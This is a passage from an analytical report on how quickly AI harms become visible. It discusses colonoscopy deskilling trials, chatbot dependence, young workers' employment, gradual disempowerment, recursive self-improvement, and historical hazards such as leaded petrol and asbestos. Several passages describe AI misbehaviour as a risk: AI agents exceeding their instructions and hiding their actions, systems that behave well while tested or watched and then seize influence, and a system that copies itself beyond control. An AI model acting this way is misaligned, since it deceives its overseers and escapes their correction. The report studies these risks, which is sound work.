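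This comparison makes it unlikely that company filings will reveal a diffuse harm that the press has missed. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The comparison provides no direct evidence about harms that nobody has noticed, since all of the incidents were already public. It also does not show that the companies broke the law, because the filings exist to protect investors, and damage to Turkish journalism may cost Alphabet nothing.

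Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents whose risk type companies did not mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. These figures overstate disclosure, because a vague warning that AI may produce inaccurate results counts as disclosure of any incident of that type.

### Can anyone invent a hidden harm?

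If databases and filings both tend to miss slow harms, the absence of a particular slow harm from them is weak evidence that it isn't happening. A critic can fairly object that this reasoning lets people allege any number of hidden harms and treat every failure to find one as proof that it is well hidden.

The objection is right about some claims. A claim of hidden harm deserves to be taken seriously when the person making it can describe a mechanism that would cause the harm, a signal that would appear if it were happening, and a study that could detect that signal. The complaint that AI is quietly making us less human fails this test, but the claim that doctors who work with an AI detector will find fewer growths without it meets all three conditions. That claim could still turn out to be false when it is studied.

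The more likely a study was to detect a harm, the more a negative result should reassure us. Suppose we think there is a 25% chance that an AI product causes a hidden harm, and a 2% chance that such a harm would appear in an incident database. If we find no entry, then by Bayes' rule the probability of harm falls only from 25% to 24.6%.

Now suppose researchers run a study that has an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. A negative result lowers the probability that the harm exists to about 7%, and a positive result raises it to about 84%. After two or three good studies with negative results, someone who still believed the harm exists would need a new reason.

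The same standard applies to people who deny that hidden harms exist. They can cite the absence of reports only to the extent that someone would have reported the harm. Mengesha and his co-authors give no estimate if the plausible estimates of a harm differ by more than a factor of 100, or if experts cannot agree on a range. They call this rule principled abstention. In their trials of the method, they could not say whether AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt. Abstaining does not justify assuming that the harm is zero or that it is catastrophic.

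The drawback of this standard is that nobody can specify in advance the signal of a harm they haven't thought of. Broad monitoring, such as searching social media for complaints, can reveal some unexpected harms. Nobody can yet observe what future systems will do, so claims about them have to rest on mechanisms, the behavior of present systems, and the history of other technologies.

### Endoscopists working without AI

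Colonoscopy is an unusually good setting for testing whether AI erodes skill. An endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

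In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial in which the AI was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

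In the three months before they had the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI might have caused the drop. The trial randomised which days used AI, but it did not randomise patients between the earlier and later periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and a change in those reasons could have affected the result. A 2026 review, *Augmentation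 or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

It is also unclear how much the drop would matter to patients. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063). They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a real loss, but the doctors may have missed mainly small growths.

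The Polish team also cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which using the AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If we take that gain and the six-point loss at face value, a clinic would have a higher overall detection rate than before it adopted the AI, as long as it used it for more than about 43% of examinations. Studies of everyday practice have found smaller gains than the trials, which would raise the threshold.

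The study's dates matter to the timing objection as much as the size of the effect does. If AI caused the drop, it did so within three months, but the study appeared in August 2025, more than three and a half years after the first clinic started using the software. The study was possible only because the trial happened to include days without AI, which a hospital that uses the software every day would not have for comparison.

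### The Norwegian trial

*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI reduces clinical skill and found only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a larger test from Norway. Yuichi Mori was on both research teams. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of them were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas because they do not require a laboratory report.

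| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Later measurement | While AI was in use on other days | After the AI had gone | After the AI had gone |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

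An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The inexperienced doctors' rate seems to rise, but the rise almost disappears once the statistical model accounts for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. Neither Norwegian group shows a clear loss or gain of skill. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is about what we would expect if AI had no lasting effect.

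The Norwegian intervals exclude a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, at least on the Norwegian measure, but they do not exclude a smaller one. For the experienced group, the data are consistent with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds.

Pedersen and his co-authors suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have become less watchful from being used to its help. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when the software is running. If this habit wears off after doctors stop using AI, both studies could be right and the harm would be reversible. E2, the premise that slow harms are hard to reverse by the time anyone can prove them, would then fail in this case.

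A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may have largely ignored the software. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some of them disliked its alerts. If they did ignore it, they never relied on it, and their results cannot show what reliance does. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

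A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is consistent with the Norwegian one. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, doctors' unaided detection did not decline over the three years after the AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, three years of ordinary practice can improve a doctor's skill, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

On current evidence, AI probably does not cause a large and permanent loss of skill in trained endoscopists who use it for some months, though it may make them less attentive for as long as they have it. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study included doctors who trained with AI from the start. Even the least experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had done 100 colonoscopies beforehand. Permanent loss is most plausible in doctors who start with AI, because they would have no earlier skill to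 return to. To test this, a hospital would have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then compare how both groups perform unaided several years later.

### Dependence on chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for dependence in a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The participants answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

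The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, however they used it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The randomized comparisons gave more mixed results. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

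The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. Four weeks is also short for a harm that supposedly builds up over months or years. The trial does show that dependence can be measured and that it is associated with heavy use. Testing whether use causes dependence would take something like a year-long trial that randomly assigns some participants a daily limit.

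### Young workers

Unlike the other two harms, job loss is already tracked in statistics kept by governments and payroll companies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. One plausible explanation for the gap is that AI takes over the routine tasks firms used to give beginners, while experienced staff keep their own tasks.

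Lambert and Schindler attribute the gap to remote work rather than AI. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to AI and the jobs that people can do from home are both mostly done at a computer. A firm whose staff work from home might hire fewer beginners because nobody is in the office to train them. Researchers could test the explanations by comparing exposed jobs in which people have returned to the office with exposed jobs in which they have not. If AI is responsible, young workers should be losing ground in both.

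Wu looked instead at unemployment among graduates and found no effect of AI. That result counts against a large, general loss of work for young people, but it does not contradict the 19% gap. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop is employed, and one who goes back to university is usually not counted as unemployed. These graduates would earn less or start their careers later, and if firms train fewer beginners now, there would be a shortage of experienced staff in ten years.

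Researchers noticed this possible harm fairly quickly, within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which supports T1. But the detection lag lasts until someone traces the harm to its cause, and nobody has yet done so convincingly, either here or for the Bank of Korea's figures on young South Koreans. A government that waited for agreement on the cause would not yet have helped young workers.

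## Whether risks from advanced AI arrive slowly or suddenly

The AI harms that researchers can study today, from deepfakes to missed polyps, come from systems that people largely direct, in institutions that people still run. T2, the premise that future harms will resemble present ones, assumes that this setting will last or that losing it would make little difference. Researchers who expect much more capable systems disagree about how the gravest harm would arrive. Some think humans would gradually lose control over decades, and others think they could lose it within months. A third group expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt.

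How fast AI improves does not determine how fast harm arrives. A sudden jump in ability could begin a decline in human influence that takes forty years, while gradual improvement could leave a country so dependent on fragile software that everything fails in one night.

### Slow accumulation

An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe an abrupt, large-scale event, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a decisive risk. In the standard illustration, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system acquires computers, which help it acquire factories and power stations, and it kills people because they might switch it off. A single system causes the disaster, and nothing in society is strong enough to stop it.

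An accumulative risk starts with many AI systems that each disrupt one part of society, though none could cause a disaster alone. The disruptions spread to connected parts, worsen each other and make society less able to recover. Eventually an event that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh imagines this happening in 2040. By then fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers control networks of household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

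Several moderate problems might combine into a severe one. Suppose a country can recover from a blackout as long as its spare equipment, its neighbours' help or its emergency plan works. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail in one blackout out of 1,000. If each becomes three times as likely to fail, all three fail in 27 out of 1,000. The risk that the country can't recover has then risen 27-fold, but an inspector who examined only the emergency plan would find a threefold increase.

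Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also does not say how much disruption would be too much.

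The damage from a slow-onset risk accumulates over years, without a single triggering event. Her scenario fits this only partly, because society weakens over years but most of the destruction follows the blackout.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that needs no such trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough living followers to spread them.

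If AI could do most human work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer depend on people in this way, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Households would no longer get most of their money from wages, so firms would have less reason to produce what households want. Governments would rely increasingly on taxes from AI companies and could more easily ignore their citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

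Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The decline could also look like success at first, since in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 study of how such risks develop, no single system or event causes this kind of risk, so managing it would largely concern how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

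Political influence may not depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy. A defender of the link could answer that pensioners live in states that need other people's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. These examples cannot settle the question, because nobody has observed a state that needs hardly any of its citizens.

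*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, argues that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed people for much of their work, people would lose some influence but keep a good deal of it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described both a slow and a sudden failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the slow version, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure. For example, reported crime falls because fewer victims report crimes, even though actual crime has not fallen. People gradually lose the ability to tell real improvements from measured ones. In the sudden version, some AI systems have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. Then, during a war or another emergency, many of them fail at once, and people cannot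 regain control. In this version, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a long period of growing dependence precedes a sudden loss.

### Sudden change

The usual argument for sudden change is that AI will do AI research. Better systems would find better ways to train AI, which would produce still better systems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI agents will expand the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic, one of those laboratories, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

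Faster AI progress would leave less time between a warning sign and the danger itself. Suppose researchers catch a model deceiving them in a test, and at the present pace models are two years away from being able to deceive people without getting caught. If automated research quadrupled the pace, those two years would shrink to six months. A monitoring system that takes a year to build would then be ready six months late instead of in time.

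A feedback loop does not necessarily produce acceleration, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can drive without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. In their model this happens if

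*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The term *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. The term *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

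The paper estimates that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so *r* is 1. It takes *c* to be about 6.5. The condition then requires *e* to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers think the staff overestimated the gain and human work is only one input to research.

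But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. In a hypothetical case where productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the most recent figure would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. They report that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the group called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

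Acceleration could also begin and then fade. Laboratories might run short of data or of computing power for experiments, or AI agents might exhaust the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. This view fits a test in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already improved dozens of times. Each model could spend up to $10,000, enough by METR's rough estimate to pay people for a further speedup of about 4%. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions.

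### How fast AI is improving

METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 figures, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

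Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much broader achievement than building another AI system. In an August 2025 survey on acceleration itself, cited by Cunningham's group, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

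These figures don't measure how soon harm would begin or when anyone would notice it. A model that can do a week's programming might harm nobody, while a much weaker one might give slightly bad advice to millions of people. But rapid progress makes slow harms harder to study, because researchers may still be measuring the effects of one generation of AI when people have moved on to the next. The software in the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, was older than ChatGPT.

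### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves rapidly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which was powerful but took a long time to change how people lived and worked. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the distinction with legal work. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. Diffusion is often the slowest of the three, because firms must change how they work and legislators may have to change the law.

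Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Caution is one reason newer methods had not replaced them. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, partly because developers could not let the cars learn from unlimited crashes. Making an AI system more intelligent does not remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI through audits and monitoring, even if its goals do not perfectly match human goals.

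Their best-known critics are at the AI Futures Project, a California research group that published *AI 2027*. In that scenario, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years. The group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

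The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research immediately, without having to persuade cautious customers or wait for a regulator. The group expects this to start a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. It accepts audits and monitoring as safeguards for AI of roughly human ability but doubts that they would contain much more capable AI.

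In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that critics confuse having access to AI with using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because obstacles outside the system would remain. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it.

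The two sides use different measures of adoption, and both sets of figures are too old to describe use in late 2026. The more important disagreement is about where the gravest risks would arise. Slow diffusion offers some protection if they arise in hospitals, courts and offices, but much less if they arise inside AI laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That claim became harder to defend after the test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Those incidents show that development can do harm, but not that it can lead to a permanent loss of control.

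Gradual disempowerment could also happen if AI diffuses slowly, through decades of ordinary adoption. People would have plenty of time to adapt, provided they noticed the problem while they still had enough influence to correct it.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They therefore favour resilience, meaning the capacity to respond to effects that nobody foresaw, over simply waiting. They and the AI Futures Project support early action through transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports.

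### What present harms can show about future ones

Present misuse of AI is a good guide to future misuse, because people who want to defraud, blackmail or attack others will probably still want to when AI is more capable. Victims will still notice many of these harms. But more capable AI could make the harm more serious and harder to undo. A fraud victim can alert the bank and perhaps recover the money, while people who discover an engineered pathogen only a week after its release may be unable to contain it.

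AI agents also already exceed their instructions at times, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Future agents may likewise break into systems or ignore limits while pursuing an assigned goal. It is less certain that people will continue to notice, since more capable agents could be better at hiding their actions, though better monitoring might offset this. Today's incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can overstep, but weaker evidence that people will always catch them.

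Loss of skill and dependence on chatbots are partly relevant to the risks from advanced AI. People already rely on AI for some tasks. Trials so far have not found a large and lasting loss of skill, but reliance could do more harm once nobody could work without AI.

Other mechanisms have no close counterpart today. AI systems assist with AI research, but people still set its direction. No economy has stopped needing most human workers, and no government can do without its officials and soldiers. No AI system has become so powerful that people could not switch it off. Victims of present harms can generally still go to court, vote or take their business elsewhere. T3, the premise that institutions can respond in time once a harm has surfaced, depends on those powers, which gradual disempowerment would weaken.

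Collecting more examples of present harms would not solve this problem. Suppose researchers took a random sample of 1,000 deepfakes and found that every one had surfaced within months. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 deepfakes take longer to surface, but they would still know nothing about how quickly people would notice that a government had stopped depending on its citizens.

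T2 is therefore reasonable for many kinds of misuse, uncertain for agents and loss of skill, and unsupported for harms that would require a different kind of society or a far more powerful AI. This lack of support does not prove that those harms will happen. Where present harms are no guide, people who predict a catastrophe and people who dismiss it must both rely on arguments about mechanisms, and those arguments contain untested steps.

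### Four cases

Both slow and sudden risks may come with plenty of warning or none. Reacting to a harm works only if people can detect it and respond before the point of no return, so a risk's speed alone does not tell us whether to act early.

| Case | Hypothetical example | Chance that reaction succeeds | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with visible warning | Data centres for AI raise household electricity bills a little each year | Good, if the harm is reversible | Ordinary rules once the harm is clear |
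| Slow, without visible warning | People lose influence over government while wages and GDP rise | Poor, unless someone measures the decline in time | Regular measurement, and preserving people's ability to take over from AI |
| Sudden, with visible warning | Tests show that models can almost carry out a major cyberattack unaided | Depends on how much time the warning leaves | Limits that take effect when a test result crosses a set level |
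| Sudden, without visible warning | A system passes every test, then copies itself beyond anyone's control | Very poor | Safeguards already in place, or limits on building or using such systems |

Suppose regulators notice the rise in electricity bills after one year and take four more to make data centres pay more of the cost. If they can still compensate households twenty years after the rise begins, they have acted with fifteen years to spare. Acting before the rise might do harm, because regulators could misjudge its size or discourage a useful investment. Although this risk is slow, there is little reason to act early beyond publishing the bills.

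Suppose an AI agent disables a country's payment system. Everyone notices within a day, but the damage to businesses is irreversible after a week, and a new security law takes two years. The harm surfaces as quickly as the timing objection requires, yet a law passed in response would come almost two years too late. The case for acting early is stronger here than with electricity bills, provided the attack is likely enough to worry about and some available measure would reduce the danger at a reasonable cost.

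Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release may give a laboratory several months' notice of a risk that would otherwise have arrived without warning. The notice is useful only if the test measures the right ability and someone has the authority to delay the release. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends, the laboratory would be no better prepared and perhaps overconfident.

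A single risk can also belong to different rows at different times. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, trust and security deteriorate slowly and partly in view, so governments could repair much of the damage as it appears. The attack on the power grids, however, is sudden, so backup generators help only if someone has already installed them.

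## Past technologies whose slow harms followed visible ones

T2, the premise that future AI harms will resemble present ones, relies on the reasoning that because a technology's harms have been easy to see so far, any others will be too. Nobody can check this against future AI, but people have reasoned the same way about older technologies whose outcomes we now know.

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the fullest official histories in volumes of case studies in 2001 and 2013. It asked specialists when the first credible warning of each hazard appeared and what regulators did about it. The agency's *Introduction* (2013) acknowledges that in most of the cases warnings existed and nobody acted on them, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

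### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted more powerful engines, but the petrol in them tended to ignite too early, which made them knock. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, found that tetraethyl lead prevented this. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) describes what followed. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised public health concerns with General Motors, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data, though he was confident that nobody could detect any lead in an average street.

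Sales of leaded petrol began in 1923. In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and he died within days. Four of his colleagues also died, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. New York banned sales of the fuel. In May 1925, seven months after the deaths, the Surgeon General brought industry and public health experts together in Washington, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee investigated. A defender of T3, the premise that institutions can respond in time once a harm has surfaced, could cite this response as strong evidence.

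At the same meeting, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department disagreed. He said that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings, and since none had been found, he considered the fuel safe.

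This is essentially the timing objection. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the manufacturer, and a week earlier he had privately expressed sympathy with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public altogether. But his argument would have been weak even from a disinterested witness, because a slight loss of intelligence in millions of children would not have looked like a poisoning after 27 months or even 27 years.

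The committee on leaded petrol spent seven months examining 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, the industry paid for all the research on leaded petrol.

Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading researcher, compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same factory who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. His critics replied that everyone in the factory had breathed the fumes, so he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson objected that a common level of lead was not necessarily natural or harmless. He and his colleagues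 showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had compared people who had absorbed a lot of lead with people who had absorbed somewhat less, which would hide much of the harm.

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors planned to fit to new cars to clean their exhaust. Makers of lead additives sued, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm it aims to prevent. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead level in the average American's blood fell by 37%.

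Needleman, the co-author of this history, published his best-known study in 1979. He measured the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and linked higher levels to IQ scores about five points lower on average. So the first effective rule came six years before the study that did most to establish the harm. Needleman was a party to the dispute, and the industry attacked him personally, so his judgements about its motives call for some caution, but the dates do not depend on those judgements.

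### X-rays and radium

Wilhelm Röntgen published his discovery of X-rays in 1895, and reports of injured eyes and skin appeared in 1896. Lambert, in *Radiation* (2001), writes that Thomas Edison's assistant, Clarence Dally, suffered such severe skin damage that he lost an arm and died in 1904. In more than 200 papers published between 1900 and 1904, William Rollins, a Boston dentist, urged doctors to use as little radiation as possible and explained how to shield the equipment, but many ignored him. The German Radiological Society published the first set of protection rules in 1913.

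The cancers caused by radium paint took longer to attract attention than its more visible harms. During the First World War, young women in New Jersey and elsewhere painted luminous dials with paint containing radium. They swallowed some of it when they pointed their brushes with their lips. Doctors recorded the first bone cancer among these women in 1923. Harrison Martland, a local pathologist, began to investigate in 1925 and published his findings in 1929. Researchers eventually studied 55 such cancers in a group of nearly 3,000 women.

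In the year that Martland began, the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed limiting radiation exposure each month to a hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. This comes to roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the present limit for workers. A radiographer might have received that dose every year without ever seeing a burn. According to Lambert, the people who set limits in the 1920s seem not to have realised that cancer could develop long after exposure.

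Basing radiation limits on skin damage was a sensible way to prevent burns. Skin reddens only above a certain dose, so a low enough limit prevents burns altogether. But regulators now assume that every dose adds some risk of cancer. An international meeting accepted in 1949 that there might be no completely safe level, but Britain had no specific legal rules on radiation until 1961. In the meantime, shoe shops used X-ray machines to fit children's shoes.

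It was possible to act early on X-rays without banning them. They were valuable to doctors from the start, and many people would probably have died if they had been banned in 1896. Rollins's shielding would have let doctors keep using them while preventing burns and some cancers that nobody yet expected.

### Asbestos

Even the first asbestos harm to attract attention developed slowly. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said ten people had been working in the room when he started, and he was the only one still alive. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos* (2001), note that nobody checked his account. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling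 the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

The first health study of asbestos workers appeared in 1930 and covered 363 people. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those who had done so for less than four, so examining only recent recruits would have missed the disease. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

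Cancer took longer still. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that people who had worked for 20 years or more at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported on 47 people with mesothelioma, a cancer that grows in the membranes around the lungs or the abdominal organs and that few doctors ever saw. All but two of these patients had been near asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer appeared about 40 years later on average.

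The delay gave asbestos companies a defence that nobody could refute in time. Factories gradually became less dusty, so a company could always say that the people now falling ill had worked under the old conditions. Finding out whether the new conditions were safe would take another 20 to 40 years, and by then the conditions would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". As late as 1964, researchers suggested that fatal hazards might have been completely eliminated in parts of the Rochdale factory. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they could similarly say, perhaps correctly, that the findings of any slow study apply only to older models.

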